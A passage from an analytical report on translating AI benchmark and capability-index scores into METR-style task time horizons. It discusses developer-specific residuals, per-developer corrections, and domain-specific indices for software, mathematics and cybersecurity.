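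If scores rise by 14.2 points a year, the rate Epoch AI found for reasoning models, these doubling times correspond to 5.6 points per doubling in cybersecurity and 5.0 in software. The slopes are close enough that one conversion might work for both domains, with a different starting level for each. Some agreement is expected, though, because METR's suite also contains cybersecurity tasks. BRIDGE's times for hacking challenges also fit the competition times fairly well, but that check covered only 13 tasks.

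Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above AISI's trend. Their exact horizons are uncertain because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon, so the published figures understate what the models can do with more tokens.

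*WeirdML Time Horizons* covers WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Time horizons on the benchmark rise from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. METR measured 4 minutes and 12 hours for these models, though it used a slightly different version of GPT-4. The two models are 29 ECI points apart, so each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 4.4 points on WeirdML and 3.8 on METR's suite.

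The WeirdML levels are much less reliable than the slope, because nobody timed people on the tasks. Four language models estimated the human times, and their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's creator also estimated the times for three tasks and got figures three to eight times lower than the models'. Calibrating to the creator's estimates brings the horizons close to METR's, which the creator thinks is probably a coincidence. The slope isn't fully independent evidence, since WeirdML is one of the benchmarks in the ECI.

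The WeirdML data also show that the time a task takes a person can fail to reflect what makes it hard for a model. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when the creator counted only very high scores as success than when modest scores were enough. A very high score on one problem might take one clever idea and little code, while a modest score on another might take a lot of routine code. Both could take a person the same time, but the routine code would probably be easier for a model.

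Computer use departs further from the software pattern. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces 108 long desktop tasks and compares human times with the average partial scores of five models. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76% were hard for the models. But 44% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were also hard for the models, and only 11% of these short tasks were easy for them. In one task, a moving pop-up of a kind that people close easily had shifted before the model could click on it.

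A larger gap between the software and computer-use constants wouldn't fix this, because the short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to length. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that horizon trends from software transfer only partially to computer use. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) finds METR's method useful for summarising success on Project Euler's problems, but treats the resulting horizons as specific to that benchmark and its human baseline.

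### How developers' models differ

If developers concentrate on different skills, a conversion will consistently overestimate or underestimate the time horizons of each developer's models. Ho and colleagues looked for this pattern in their residuals, the differences between a model's actual benchmark score and the score that its overall ability predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks with images.

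Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns across many benchmarks. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation among models, then the one that accounts for the most remaining variation. The first component is close to a general ability score. It captures about half the variation, and every benchmark with a large weight in it has a positive weight.

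The second component gives positive weight to tests of computer use, office work and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 scores lowest. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". It is only borderline significant, meaning barely larger than the components that random data would produce. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing results using those of similar models, which adds some doubt.

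Claudiness, the second component, could explain the errors in Ho and colleagues' conversion. Compared with METR's measurements on the original suite, their formula gave horizons that were too short for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 and too long for GPT-5. All three errors are in the direction you would expect if METR's tasks depend on the same skills as Claudiness. Adding Claudiness to the regression would test this properly, but the estimate would be noisy because so few models have been measured.

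How long the conversion keeps working may depend on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI suggests that one underlying ability may improve everything, or that developers may be improving many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all. In the second case, a developer could raise its models' ability scores by improving their mathematics or vision without lengthening their time horizons. The Claudiness component is slight evidence for the second explanation.

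Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability score explains much of why its horizon looks short for a strong general model. METR measured 39 minutes for its June 2025 preview, compared with about 90 for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's fit, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 0.27 units below GPT-5. Applying Ho and colleagues' slope to that difference and to GPT-5's 137 minutes gives a predicted horizon of about 50 minutes. This is approximate because the two scales differ somewhat, but the measured horizon is only 11 minutes shorter, which is well within METR's usual uncertainty.

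The conversion may need a different adjustment for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of these models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the horizons predicted from their scores too long. But gpt-oss-120b, the one example discussed so far, had a longer horizon than its score predicted.

### A fixed correction for each developer

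The simplest remedy is to multiply each developer's predictions by a constant based on its earlier models. Nine models released before 2026 allow a rough test. A line fitted to their ECI scores and corrected TH1.1 horizons has a slope of about 4.5 ECI points per doubling of the horizon.

| Model | Developer | ECI | Predicted (minutes) | Measured (minutes) | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
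| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Anthropic | 130 | 8.4 | 11 | 1.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 141.8 | 52 | 60 | 1.16 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 59 | 39 | 0.65 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 117 | 121 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 | 184 | 203 | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 152 | 251 | 294 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153 | 292 | 222 | 0.76 |
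| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 153.3 | 306 | 354 | 1.16 |

The three Claude models' horizons are on average 21% longer than predicted, and the five OpenAI models' are 6% shorter. Correcting for these developer averages raises the prediction for Claude Opus 4.6 from 6.6 hours to 8.0, against a measured 12.0, and lowers the prediction for GPT-5.3 Codex from 8.0 hours to 7.5, against a measured 5.8. Both predictions improve, but most of the error in each remains.

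These corrections could easily be due to chance. The nine models typically lie 0.36 doublings from the line, so an average over three models could be off by about 0.2 doublings, and the Claude correction is only 0.28. OpenAI's ratios range from 0.65 to 1.16, so one constant describes its models badly. Most of the scores are from September 2026 and did not exist when the two newer models came out.

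A forecaster who corrected for developer in February 2026 would have made the forecasts for Opus 4.6 and Codex worse. In that forecaster's regression, Anthropic's earlier models had fallen slightly below their predicted horizons, and several of OpenAI's had exceeded theirs. Correcting for this pattern would have lowered the Opus forecast and raised the Codex one. But METR's result for Opus was above the uncorrected forecast, and its result for Codex was below it.

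The two regressions probably disagree because they use different ability scores. The forecaster's score uses only tests of difficult reasoning and long tasks, while the ECI also includes tests on which Claude models are relatively weak. The ECI may therefore understate a Claude model's ability at METR's tasks even if the forecaster's score doesn't. A correction estimated for one index can't be applied to another, and it may not hold for a developer's later models if the developer's priorities change.

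If forecasters use a correction at all, they should shrink it towards zero when it rests on few models. The February forecaster reasoned this way about Google. Gemini 3 Pro's horizon had come out 18.5% below the fitted value, and the forecaster expected Gemini 3.1 Pro to fall short too, but by less.

### Indices for single domains

A forecaster could use an ability score based on tasks more like METR's instead of correcting for the developer. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' abilities using only benchmarks from that domain. A model needs results on at least two of those benchmarks to get a score.

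The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI built the cyber index by adding 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and refitting all the benchmarks together. The cyber index includes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that has no score on the general index. METR also tested an early version, though not necessarily the same one.

Epoch AI rescales every domain index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the general index. This makes a single model's scores comparable across indices. If a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, its mathematics results are what Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 160. But the rescaling hides differences in long-run progress between domains, because GPT-5 is set 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every domain.

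The reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are near opposite ends of the Claudiness component, so rescaling to them distorts software scores. If their software scores are 132 and 148 before rescaling, rescaling moves them to 130 and 150, which stretches the gap from 16 points to 20. A balanced model with 155 in both software and general ability then gets a software score of 158.75, although it has no special strength in software.

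The stretching does no harm if the forecaster fits a new conversion to the software scores, because the points per doubling stretch by the same factor. But if the forecaster put a software score into a formula fitted to general scores, the extra 3.75 points in this example would make the predicted horizon 83% too long.

A software index should predict METR's horizons better than the general score does if models' software and general abilities differ by more than the extra noise from using fewer benchmarks. Suppose the general score has a typical error of 1.4 points. An index with a quarter as many equally informative benchmarks would have twice that error, 2.8 points. It would predict better only if the two abilities typically differed by more than $\sqrt{2.8^2 - 1.4^2}$, or about 2.4 points.

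The gain may be small. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, not much higher than the 0.68 between categories. Coding benchmarks can also differ from METR's tasks. SWE-bench Verified, which had a negative R-squared in Ho and colleagues' test, consists mostly of bug fixes that take under an hour, and its annotators estimated times for engineers who already know the code, whereas METR times newcomers. METR's longer tasks also include building and training systems from scratch. If a developer trains its models heavily on bug fixes, the models' SWE-bench scores could rise much faster than their time horizons.

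Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Epoch AI's software index predicts METR's horizons better than the general index does. A test would have to fit both conversions to the same models and compare their errors on models left out of the fit. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex would be a useful pair to leave out, because Codex scores 1.2 points higher on the general index but METR measured a horizon twice as long for Opus. At 4.3 points per doubling of the horizon, Opus would have to score about 4.5 points higher than Codex on a software index to account for the difference.
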